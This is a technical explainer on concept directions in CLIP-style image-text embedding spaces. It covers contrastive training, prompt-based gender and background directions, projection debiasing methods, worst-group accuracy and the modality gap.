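# Linear concept directions in CLIP-style image-text embedding spaces

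## The shared image-text space and the idea of a concept direction

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for texts, that turn their inputs into vectors in a common space. Training moves the vector of an image toward that of its caption and away from those of other captions. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. People use such models to sort, search and filter images by typing words, without first collecting labelled examples.

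Because texts and images share a space, the difference between two text vectors can also describe a difference between images. Subtracting the vector for "a photo of a woman" from the vector for "a photo of a man" gives a concept direction, along which images are meant to vary by the gender of the person in them and by little else. One can rank images along this direction, shift an image's vector along it, or remove the vector's component along it so that a classifier stops relying on gender. How well this works depends on the geometry of the space, which results from training.

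### How training makes the space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder on them from scratch. Each encoder turns its input, a picture or a caption, into a list of numbers. A learned linear map then carries each list into the shared space, where the model divides it by its length to produce the embedding. Since every embedding has length one, the dot product $x \cdot t$ of an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$ equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

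Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in CLIP) and computes all $N^2$ cosines, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. The contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot t_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is the log-probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of the whole batch, and the second is the log-probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range to produce confident probabilities, so the loss divides them by a small number $\tau$, the temperature. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a candidate whose cosine is 0.02 higher than another's is about seven times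 as probable. The loss compares whole captions with whole images and has no term for gender, colour or any other single concept, so any concept directions are a by-product of training.

Researchers still use the original recipe. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 30 combinations of encoder sizes with the 2021 loss and OpenCLIP, an open-source library for training and running these models. The other large family is Google's SigLIP, which replaces the batch-wide softmax above with a sigmoid loss applied to each image-caption pair separately (*When Does Sharing Work?*, 2026). Its second generation is multilingual, and Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, report better zero-shot classification than the first at every model size. They also applied de-biasing techniques to the training data, which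 matters to anyone who measures a gender direction in the model. SigLIP 2 encoders hold the top nine places in the ranking of *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Meta's Perception Encoder Core, which *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) tested alongside SigLIP 2, has the same two-encoder design.

### A zero-shot classifier is already a direction

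To classify images with such a model, one writes a prompt for each class, embeds the prompts, and gives each image the class whose prompt has the highest cosine with it. This is a zero-shot classifier, meaning that it isn't trained on labelled images. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand object classes, Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label, and by another 3.5 by averaging each class's prompt embeddings over 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

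They also point out what kind of object this classifier is: a logistic regression with no bias term, whose weights come from the text encoder. With two prompts $a$ and $b$ the probability of $a$ is

$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{t_a\cdot x/\tau}}{e^{t_a\cdot x/\tau}+e^{t_b\cdot x/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t_a-t_b)\cdot x/\tau}}$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $(t_a - t_b)\cdot x > 0$. Choosing between two prompts therefore amounts to taking the sign of $d \cdot x$, with $d = t_a - t_b$. Every two-class zero-shot classifier is a concept direction, whether or not its user thinks of it as one. With more classes, the border between any two of them is a flat surface of the same kind.

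Subtracting the two embeddings cancels whatever they have in common, such as the part due to "a photo of a". The length of $d$ affects the model's confidence but not its choice. The threshold is zero, wherever the images lie in the space. Because $d$ measures a contrast between two written options, a photograph of an empty beach also gets a positive or negative score on the man-woman direction. The two options don't have to be opposites in the space. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) found that antonyms are not negatives of each other in CLIP.

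### What "linear" claims, and the evidence from text

The identity above is algebraic, so it holds for any two prompts, even in a space with no sensible structure. People who call concepts linear are making a stronger claim, that a concept adds roughly the same vector whatever else is in the scene. The step from "blue car" to "red car" should roughly equal the step from "blue house" to "red house", so that the four embeddings form an approximate parallelogram. If so, a direction measured in one setting works in all of them.

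Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, made this precise. Take captions that combine one value from each of several factors, say a colour and an object. Their embeddings are decomposable if

$$u_{(\text{colour},\,\text{object})} = u_0 + u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{object}}$$

for every combination, with $u_0$ the overall mean. An equivalent condition is that the difference between two embeddings never depends on what their captions share. Real embeddings satisfy this only approximately, but the best additive fit is easy to compute: the vector for "red" is the mean of all captions containing "red", minus the overall mean. Trager and colleagues call these vectors ideal words.

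The loss treats dot products as log-probabilities. If the probability of a caption given an image is a factor for colour times a factor for object, its logarithm is a sum of two terms. Trager and colleagues prove that, when the image embeddings span the space, each caption embedding is the sum of a colour vector and an object vector if and only if the probability factors in this way. Real concepts are not that independent, so the theorem makes approximate additivity plausible but does not show how good the approximation is.

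They measured the additive fit on CLIP's text encoder. For captions built from MIT-States, a dataset of 245 objects and 115 adjectives, the mean squared distance between the additive fit and the true embedding was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between two random captions. For UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58. These ratios make the additive model look better than it is, because the mean squared distance between pairs is about twice the variance. Guessing the overall mean would score about 0.39 on MIT-States, so the additive fit removes about two fifths of the variance. Even this estimate should be treated with caution, because for an untrained encoder on UT Zappos the paper gives an error of 0.10 against a pair distance of 0.14. That is worse than guessing the mean, which is impossible for a best additive fit.

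Captions that repeat the same words have roughly additive embeddings even in an untrained encoder with random weights. Strings that are related in meaning but share no words, such as "king, queen, man, woman, boy, girl" or pairs of countries and capitals, show this structure only after training. The regularity of a prompt contrast therefore comes partly from the template's repeated wording and partly from what the model has learned. Trager and colleagues found measurably weaker additivity in sets containing idioms such as "cold shoulder" or "big apple".

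A more practical test of the additive approximation is whether it lowers classification accuracy. MIT-States images can be classified by adjective and object using either 28,175 caption embeddings, one per combination, or 360 ideal words. The ideal words got 11.5% of pairs right, compared with 7.7% for the caption embeddings. On UT Zappos they did slightly worse, with 10.8% against 12.4%. Both tasks are hard and accuracy was low throughout, but treating the concepts as additive did little harm to it.

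### The evidence from images

Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap), so none of this automatically applies to images. Bhalla and colleagues tested images as groundwork for SpLiCE, their method of rewriting an image embedding as a weighted sum of word embeddings. They placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and a second in the bottom right, embedded the composite, and solved for the weights that best rebuild its embedding from those of the two pictures. For text, they appended one caption to another.

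| Inputs | Weight of first | Weight of second | Cosine between rebuilt and true embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT-States images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The weights are close to one half, as they should be if a composite embeds near the average of its parts. The cosines overstate the fit. A cosine of 0.76 means that the two parts account for 58% of the composite's squared length (0.76²) and leave 42% unexplained. Unrelated pictures would also account for some of that 58%, because all CLIP image embeddings point in broadly similar directions. For instance, if any two images had a cosine of 0.5, the best approximation of one image from two unrelated ones would use weights of one third each and have a cosine of 0.58 with it.

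Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, ran a similar test closer to practical use. They made 300,000 composites by pasting objects onto backgrounds, and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of the object alone and the background alone. With encoders of the same size (ViT-B/16), the mean cosine was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2, an image model trained without text. They did not centre the embeddings either, so a model whose embeddings all point in similar directions would score well for that reason alone, which may explain part of SigLIP 2's lead.

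*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) has the cleanest figures, because it reports the share of variance explained, a measure that a common mean does not inflate. Writing a two-object scene as the sum of two object vectors, with a separate vector for each position, explained 84% of the variance for CLIP's embeddings of rendered images and 92% for captions, compared with 53% and 69% for random baselines. In scenes of simple solids, the researchers also edited embeddings by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, and a classifier gave the intended result 98% of the time. This fell to 86% when the object vectors came from pictures of a single object, which suggests that a vector measured in one context does not transfer perfectly to another.

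Additivity is weaker within a single object. Uselis and colleagues could not capture the step from concepts ("red", "cube") to the object's vector with a simple network, and the rule changed from one combination to the next. This fits the older finding that CLIP often matches a picture to a caption that swaps the colours of two objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) shows that a classifier trained on the image embeddings alone can still tell which colour belongs to which object. The weaker additivity within objects is a concern for anyone building a gender direction, because gender is a property of the person in the picture rather than a separate object.

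Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that, under idealised conditions, a model that handles every unseen combination of concepts must have additive embeddings with perpendicular concept directions. They find that CLIP, SigLIP and DINO have this structure only partially. Some researchers avoid plain addition because the sum of two unit vectors generally does not lie on the unit sphere. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) builds on a framework that first maps image embeddings to a flat tangent space and performs addition there. Approximate linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but it needs to be checked for each concept.

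### Projecting out, and the linear probe

To remove a concept one subtracts from each embedding its component along the concept direction. For a direction $v$ of length one,

$$P = I - vv^{\top}, \qquad Px = x - (v\cdot x)\,v$$

Since $v \cdot v = 1$, we have $v \cdot Px = 0$ for every image. If $v$ is the man-woman direction scaled to length one, the two prompts now score equally on every photograph. For several directions, $P = I - VV^{\top}$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The matrix $P$ is symmetric, so $t\cdot(Px) = (Pt)\cdot x$, and editing the image gives the same score as editing the prompt, before any rescaling.

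Projecting out $v$ guarantees the tie, but whether it removes the attribute depends on additivity. Suppose that changing the attribute moves an embedding by $\delta_c$ in context $c$. After projection, $\delta_c - (v\cdot\delta_c)\,v$ remains, which is zero only if $\delta_c$ is parallel to $v$. If the direction of $\delta_c$ varies between contexts, it can't be parallel to $v$ in all of them, so part of the change remains in some contexts, and another classifier may detect it.

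The usual way to look for a concept direction in image embeddings is to train a linear probe. The encoder is frozen, and a linear classifier $w\cdot x + b$ is trained on embeddings of labelled images to predict the attribute. The probe has the same form as a zero-shot classifier, plus a threshold, but its weights come from labelled examples instead of text. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues compared, a fully trained linear classifier beat the zero-shot one by 10 to 25 points, so the direction a prompt supplies is usually not the best one available in the image embeddings. Char and colleagues found that, for most image encoders, enlarging the text encoder beyond some size lowered zero-shot accuracy, while probe accuracy stayed level or improved.

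### Datasets and worst-group accuracy

Four datasets recur in this research. Waterbirds shows birds against land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds while ignoring the background. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is usually to classify hair as blond or not while ignoring gender. FairFace contains face photographs balanced across seven race categories, with labels for race, gender and age. FACET, from Meta, labels people in everyday photographs by occupation or activity, and by perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone.

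Average accuracy hides the failures that matter here, because a classifier that goes by the background is right whenever the background is typical. Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of class $y$ and attribute $a$, and report the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{y,\,a}\ \Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid y, a)$$

Trager and colleagues measured zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds as 84.4% on average and 45.3% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 87.6% and 72.8%. Zaazou and Thomas tested a smaller CLIP on Waterbirds, using test groups of equal size, and got 74.5% and 51.3%. SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9% in the same test. Random guessing would score 50% with two classes, so neither the smaller CLIP nor SigLIP 2 does appreciably better than that on its worst group.

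## Building a concept direction from text prompts

Building a direction for an attribute from text takes a few lines of code, and most of the decisions concern wording.

### The procedure

1. Choose the contrast: name the values of the attribute (male and female, or land and water) and decide what should stay fixed.
2. Write matched prompts that differ only in the word for the value, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor".
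3. Repeat the pair in other templates, with other nouns and with synonyms. Embed all the prompts and average the embeddings for each value.
4. Subtract one average from the other.
5. Divide the result by its length.

With $K$ matched pairs of embeddings $t_k^{+}$ and $t_k^{-}$, this gives

$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(t_k^{+} - t_k^{-}\right), \qquad v = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

The additive model of the previous section explains why the prompts should match. With $u$ for the attribute vectors and $c$ for the context vectors, it gives

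$$d = (u_{+} - u_{-}) + (\bar{c}_{+} - \bar{c}_{-})$$

where $\bar{c}_{+}$ and $\bar{c}_{-}$ are the average context vectors on the two sides. The second bracket is zero if both sides use the same contexts. If the male prompts mention doctors more often than the female ones do, $d$ points partly towards doctors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) uses the same difference of means to steer an image generator through its text encoder. It warns that a biased set of pairs entangles attributes, and its remedy is to ask the language model that writes the pairs for balanced ones.

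Word order should match too, because the text encoder is sensitive to position. *TIE* (2026), which studies CLIP text embeddings in image generators, cites earlier work in which generators were more likely to leave out objects named later in the prompt.

### Several groups and many pairs

An attribute with $n$ groups needs more than one direction. Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the average embeddings of the groups. The differences $a_i = p_i - p_1$ for $i = 2, \dots, n$ span a subspace of at most $n-1$ dimensions. Any group can serve as the reference, since every other difference, $p_i - p_j = a_i - a_j$, lies in the same subspace.

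These differences are not perpendicular. If three groups are equally far apart, the two differences meet at 60 degrees, and subtracting the component along each separately would remove their overlap twice. The correct projection puts the differences in the columns of a matrix $A$ and uses

$$P = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

*Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) includes baselines with and without this correction, but uses them for the opposite purpose, to keep only the part of an image embedding that lies in the span of a set of labels.

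Combining gender and skin tone, with two values each, gives four groups and therefore three independent differences between them. If the two attributes were additive, two directions would be enough, because Trager and colleagues show that a factor with $n_i$ values contributes only $n_i - 1$ dimensions to an additive set. The third direction captures the part of "dark-skinned woman" that is not the sum of "dark-skinned" and "woman".

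With many pairs, one can also keep the leading principal components of the differences. Put the differences in the columns of a matrix $Z$ and decompose

$$ZZ^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, u_k u_k^{\top}$$

The first component $u_1$ is the line that captures the most squared length, and $\sigma_1^2/\sum_k\sigma_k^2$ is the share it captures. Standard PCA software first subtracts the mean of the data. Here the mean of the differences is the concept direction itself, so centring removes it and returns the ways in which the pairs disagree. Switching centring off avoids this problem, as does including each difference twice, with opposite signs.

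There is no formula for how many components to keep. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) varied the number of directions it removed and found that a moderate number removed most of the attribute while largely preserving other meaning. Instead of a hard cut-off, *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) uses a calibration step that multiplies the component along $u_k$ by $1/(1+\lambda'\sigma_k^2)$, where $\lambda'$ sets the strength. Components along directions shared by many pairs nearly vanish, while those along directions that appear in only a few pairs shrink less.

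### Removing the difference or the prompts themselves

Some methods skip the subtraction and project out the prompt embeddings. A small example shows the cost. Let the first coordinate stand for being a doctor and the second for gender:

$$\text{"male doctor"} = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0), \quad \text{"female doctor"} = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0), \quad \text{"doctor"} = (0.96,\ 0.28,\ 0)$$

Suppose "male doctor" has the embedding $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, "female doctor" has $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, and the query "doctor" has $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$. All three have length one. The query is closer to "male doctor" (cosine 0.94) than to "female doctor" (0.60). Projecting out the difference between the two prompts, $(0, 1.2, 0)$, leaves $(0.96, 0, 0)$, which is equally similar to both prompts and still about doctors. Projecting out the span of the two prompts would leave the zero vector, because the span is the whole plane of the first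 two coordinates and the query lies in that plane.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, criticize earlier projection methods, including that of Chuang and colleagues, for removing more than the difference between two prompts. A vector $u$ is neutral between prompt embeddings $p_1$ and $p_2$ if $u\cdot p_1 = u\cdot p_2$, or equivalently $u\cdot(p_1-p_2)=0$. Projecting out both prompts imposes two conditions, $u\cdot p_1=0$ and $u\cdot p_2=0$, and so also removes the profession they share. Projecting out only the difference leaves the midpoint of the two prompts unchanged, because the difference of two vectors of equal length is perpendicular to their sum.

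Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a query keeps whatever lies outside the span. The example also overstates the problem for Chuang and colleagues, who project out generic prompts such as "a photo of a male" and, for CelebA, also "a photo of a male celebrity". They use prompts that name both a class and an attribute only in their calibration step, where they take the differences between them. If the generic prompts in the example were $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, -0.6, 0.8)$, with the third coordinate standing for content that the query lacks, projecting out both would remove no more of the query than projecting out their difference.

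| Removed from "doctor" | What is left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.96, 0.28, 0) |
| "male doctor" − "female doctor" | (0.96, 0, 0) |
| Both class-specific prompts | (0, 0, 0) |
| Both generic prompts | (0.96, 0, 0) |
| "male doctor" − "doctor" and "female doctor" − "doctor" | (0, 0, 0) |

In practice generic prompts share content with the query, so the loss is smaller than with class-specific prompts but not negligible. On Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.75 between the landbird prompt and the land background. Projecting out the background prompt therefore removes at least 56% (0.75²) of the landbird prompt's squared length. Some of this loss is harmless, since content that both class prompts share doesn't affect the choice between them. *TIE* notes that CLIP embeddings have a mean direction in common, which is probably also part of what is removed. A raw prompt contains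 this direction until it is cancelled by subtracting another prompt.

*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the neutral query from each group's prompt, which gives $n$ directions instead of $n-1$. The last row of the table shows this variant. In the example, the two differences span the plane, so the query vanishes again. They would be parallel, and harmless, if the query lay exactly midway between the two prompts. With real embeddings, the loss depends on where the neutral query lies relative to the midpoint. Subtracting the groups' prompts from each other avoids this problem.

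### Choosing and writing the prompts

How many pairs does one need? Suppose that all differences have the same length, that each is a common vector plus an independent error, and that the differences from any two pairs have a cosine of about $c$. The average of $K$ differences then has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{Kc}{1+(K-1)c}}$$

with the common vector. For $c = 0.5$ this is 0.71 with one pair, 0.89 with four and 0.95 with nine. Most of the benefit comes from the first handful of pairs, and no number of pairs corrects an error that they all share. Chuang and colleagues found two pairs sufficient for gender on CelebA, one for dark hair and one for blond. Some recent methods use even less text. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) writes a single generic prompt per group, "a photo of a {attribute class} person", and supplements it with five face photographs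 per group.

Generic prompts are convenient because one direction serves for every query, but the direction may depend on the context. Gerych and colleagues suggest that the step from "male nurse" to "female nurse" may differ from the step from "baby boy" to "baby girl", so they compute a new subspace for each query, using a small language model to insert the attribute words. They also add the embeddings of "a picture of a man" and "a picture of a woman" to guard against noise, which brings back the problem with raw prompts. Some evidence supports class-specific wording. When Chuang and colleagues dropped the class names from their calibration pairs, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA. Class-specific pairs seem the better choice if the classes are known in advance, and pairs spread over many contexts are a reasonable substitute if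 they are not.

Lian and colleagues leave the wording to a language model, GPT-5 in their main experiments. Given "a photo of a doctor" and the group "male", it first writes "a photo of a male doctor" and then rephrases the group word, for instance as "a photo of a man doctor" or "a photo of a masculine doctor". If $e_g$ is the embedding of the first prompt and $e_g^{(1)}, \dots, e_g^{(m)}$ are those of the variants, the group prototype is

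$$p_g = \frac{e_g + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e_g^{(i)}}{\left\lVert e_g + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e_g^{(i)}\right\rVert}$$

Each prototype is the spherical mean of its $m+1$ prompt embeddings, the unit vector with the highest total cosine similarity to them. The differences between prototypes span the attribute subspace. The argument for using variants is that "man", "gentleman" and "boy" have different connotations, so a single word represents the group poorly. Writing the variants for each query also avoids odd phrases that a fixed word list can produce, such as "boy doctor".

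Lian and colleagues tested the prototypes on image search by measuring how far the gender mix of the top thousand results departed from that of the whole collection. Plain CLIP scored 20.3, where zero means no skew. Debiasing with the first prompt alone lowered the score to 13.4, with the variants alone to 14.1, and with both to 11.8. The gain from combining them is surprisingly large, because adding one prompt to an average of several should not change the average much. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek v3.2 gave 12.0, and replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11.8, so the choice of language model made little difference.

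A weakness of this design is that the language model writes each group's variants separately, so the lists may not match. For example, "masculine" describes looks or manner as well as sex. If the male list includes it but the female list lacks "feminine", those other meanings don't cancel. It is better to ask the language model for pairs.

### Subspaces from parts of speech

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, dispense with matched prompts. They start from the idea that nouns mostly name objects while adjectives describe appearance, and look for directions in which one word class varies and the others don't. Let the columns of $X_i$ be the embeddings of the words in class $i$. The method finds $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $W$, that maximise

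$$(1-\lambda)\lVert W^{\top}X_i\rVert^2 - \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert W^{\top}X_j\rVert^2$$

The solution is the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $(1-\lambda)X_iX_i^{\top} - \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}X_jX_j^{\top}$. When $\lambda = 0$, these are the principal components of class $i$ alone. Oldfield and colleagues use $\lambda = 1/2$. They take the words from WordNet, a lexical database, and remove those that belong to more than one class, which leaves 112,219 nouns, 18,021 adjectives, 7,295 verbs and 3,910 adverbs.

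Projecting image embeddings onto the noun subspace raised zero-shot accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 57.8%, and Flowers102 accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.0%. The subspace had 500 dimensions and the ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512, so the projection removed only about a dozen directions. The calculation also has to be done in the tangent space at the mean of the embeddings. Without this step, ImageNet accuracy was 39.4%. One plausible reason is that, with the mean as origin, whatever all words have in common no longer counts as variation.

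This method separates broad kinds of property and does not isolate a single attribute such as gender, because "man" and "woman" are both nouns, and the word lists exclude words like "male" and "female" that are both noun and adjective. The same objective can also be used with a custom list. Oldfield and colleagues used 830 artists' names as the target class and all four parts of speech as the other classes. In the example they show, removing the resulting subspace stopped an image generator from imitating Qi Baishi, a painter who was not on the list. The method is therefore an option for a theme with many examples and no natural opposite.

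### Where the text encoder misleads

Negated prompts make poor contrasts. "A person without glasses" contains the word "glasses", and captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so training does little to separate the phrase from "a person with glasses" in the embedding space. Naming what is there instead, such as "a person with a bare face", is safer. Subtracting a neutral prompt ("a person") is another option, but the resulting direction also reflects the difference in length and specificity between the two prompts.

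Ambiguous words cause a different kind of error. Chuang and colleagues warn that the model may associate "white" and "black" with the colour of the photograph, yet their own prompts for race include "a photo of a white [profession]". With "doctor" in the blank, the phrase could also suggest a white coat. Trager and colleagues give the example of "green house", which has a meaning beyond its two words, and note that such combinations can be given less weight in the average. Part-of-speech subspaces don't solve the problem either, because, as Oldfield and colleagues point out, "crane" is a noun whether it means the bird or the machine.

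Some attributes are hard to put into words. Gender takes only a word or two, but a photograph's background can be almost anything. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues described land with "forest", "mountain" and "wood" as well as "land background", and water with "ocean", "beach" and "port". Such a list is always incomplete, and some entries fit both categories, since a beach is partly land. With a ResNet-50 encoder, their calibration pairs worked well by themselves for gender, but for backgrounds the pairs had to be combined with the projection built from these prompts.

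Prompts can also bring in a second attribute. "Boy" and "gentleman" both mean male, but they differ in age and social standing. Subtracting "girl" from "boy" cancels age, whereas subtracting "woman" from "boy" would mix age with gender. Matching the prompts on the second attribute does not help if that attribute is part of how people use the phrase. Writers are more likely to specify "male nurse" than "female nurse", so the two phrases may come from different kinds of captions, and the difference between their embeddings would include the difference between those captions.

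### Checks that need no images

The most informative check is to test the direction on held-out pairs. One builds $v$ from some contexts, such as half of a list of professions, and computes its cosine with each pair's embedding difference in the other half. The squared cosine is the fraction of the difference's squared length that projecting out $v$ would remove, so a cosine of 0.7 leaves about half. A negative cosine means that the difference points against $v$ in that context.

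Chuang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the text embeddings for an image generator. They fitted their calibration on 80 professions and tested it on 20 others. The average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt fell from 0.56 to 0.14 for the fitted professions and from 0.54 to 0.16 for the held-out ones. For race, the held-out distance fell from 0.69 to 0.26. The correction therefore carries over to new professions. But if the gender difference had been the same vector for every profession, calibration at the strength they used would have cut the distance to below 0.01. The difference must vary with the profession, so a single direction would miss part of it.

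A second check is to compare directions built separately from paraphrases, such as "male/female", "man/woman" and "he/she", or from different templates. Their average cosine is the $c$ in the formula for the number of pairs. If one paraphrase gives a direction that differs from all the others, it probably has a second meaning and should be removed.

The third check compares $v$ with directions for attributes that ought to be unrelated, such as age, smiling, or indoor versus outdoor scenes. Text embeddings do not fill the space evenly, so the typical cosine between unrelated contrasts is a fairer baseline than the cosine between random directions, which is usually within 0.1 of zero in 512 dimensions. If the gender direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the age direction, projecting out gender also removes 9% of the squared length of the age direction. This overlap may come from the prompts or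 from an association that the model learned from its training data. Rewriting the prompts with different words and contexts helps to distinguish the two, because overlap caused by wording should shrink, while a learned association should persist.

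## The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP-style models typically embed a photograph closer to unrelated photographs than to its own caption. Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described this modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They found it in CLIP and in models trained on video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

### Measuring the gap

Take $N$ matched pairs, with embeddings $x_i$ for the images and $t_i$ for the texts. The usual measure is the distance between the two means:

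$$\text{gap} = \lVert \bar{x} - \bar{t}\,\rVert, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i, \quad \bar{t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i$$

Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 pairs from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. The gap would be 1.41 if all images had one embedding, all captions had another, and the two were perpendicular.

Multiplying out the square shows what goes into this number:

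$$\lVert \bar{x} - \bar{t}\,\rVert^2 = c_{II} + c_{TT} - 2c_{IT}$$

Here $c_{II}$ is the average cosine between two images, $c_{TT}$ that between two texts, and $c_{IT}$ that between an image and a text. The gap therefore grows when the images become more alike, even if they are no farther from the captions, so it depends on the dataset. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of 0.875 on COCO and 0.961 on ImageNet for one model trained on unfiltered web data. It is best to measure the gap on the images and prompts you plan to use.

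*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) measures the gap as the angle between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding, which ignores their lengths. For CLIP ViT-B/32, this angle is between 71 and 75 degrees on ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets.

One can also train a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings and test it on held-out pairs. Accuracy near 50% means a linear classifier cannot separate the modalities. This test is stricter than the distance between means. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with extra loss terms to bring the modalities together. The distance between means was 0.12, compared with 0.88 under the standard loss, but the classifier was still right about 80% of the time.

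To find out whether images lie near their own captions, which neither measure shows, one compares the average of $x_i \cdot t_i$ over matched pairs with the average of $x_i \cdot t_j$ over unmatched pairs. Zero-shot classification relies on the difference between these averages, so it can work even when both are low. Mager and colleagues report an average distance of 1.38 between matched pairs after standard fine-tuning. If this is a squared distance, as in the usual definition, it corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.31.

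Schrodi and colleagues combine matched distances with distances inside each modality. With $d = (1-\cos)/2$, their relative modality gap is

$$\text{RMG} = \frac{d_{\text{matched}}}{d_{\text{matched}} + d_{\text{within}}}$$

where $d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two items of the same modality. A value above one half means that an image and its caption are, on average, farther apart than two random images or two random captions. Schrodi and colleagues computed it for models trained on CommonPool, a collection of web image-text pairs that comes in four sizes. On COCO, all the models from the two largest sizes scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

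### Cones, shells and a few coordinates

The embeddings of each modality form a cone. In CLIP, Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, and no pair had a negative cosine. A cosine of about one half means that the modality's mean embedding accounts for about half of each embedding's squared length, and that a typical embedding lies about 45 degrees from the cone's axis. In 512 dimensions, almost all directions are close to 90 degrees from any given axis, so a cone this wide covers only a tiny fraction of the sphere.

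In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) studied CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of COCO images and captions before the model scales them to length one. After they subtracted the image mean, the image vectors all had nearly the same length, averaging 7.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The images therefore form a thin shell with nothing near its centre. The shell is an ellipsoid because some coordinates vary much more than others, and it is tilted relative to the coordinate axes because the coordinates are correlated. The texts form a second, separate ellipsoidal shell. Neither shell is centred at the origin. The mean vector is 0.94 times as long as the typical deviation from it for images, and 1.03 times as long for texts.

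These figures agree with those of Liang and colleagues. The image mean is 0.94 times as long as the typical deviation from it, so it accounts for $0.94^2/(1+0.94^2)$, or 47%, of the squared length. For texts the share is 51%. With 0.47, 0.51 and the gap of 0.82, the identity above gives an average cosine of 0.15 between an image and a text. It also gives an angle of 72 degrees between the two means, which is within the range that Yi and colleagues report. Cones and off-centre shells thus both describe the same large constant part in every embedding, which differs between the modalities.

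Much of the gap between image and text embeddings lies in a few coordinates. Levi and Gilboa identified nine that indicate whether an embedding comes from an image or a text, and a linear classifier using only two of them separated COCO's images from its captions without error. Schrodi and colleagues similarly found that most coordinates have nearly equal means in the two modalities, while a few have very different means. Those few vary widely in one modality and hardly at all in the other.

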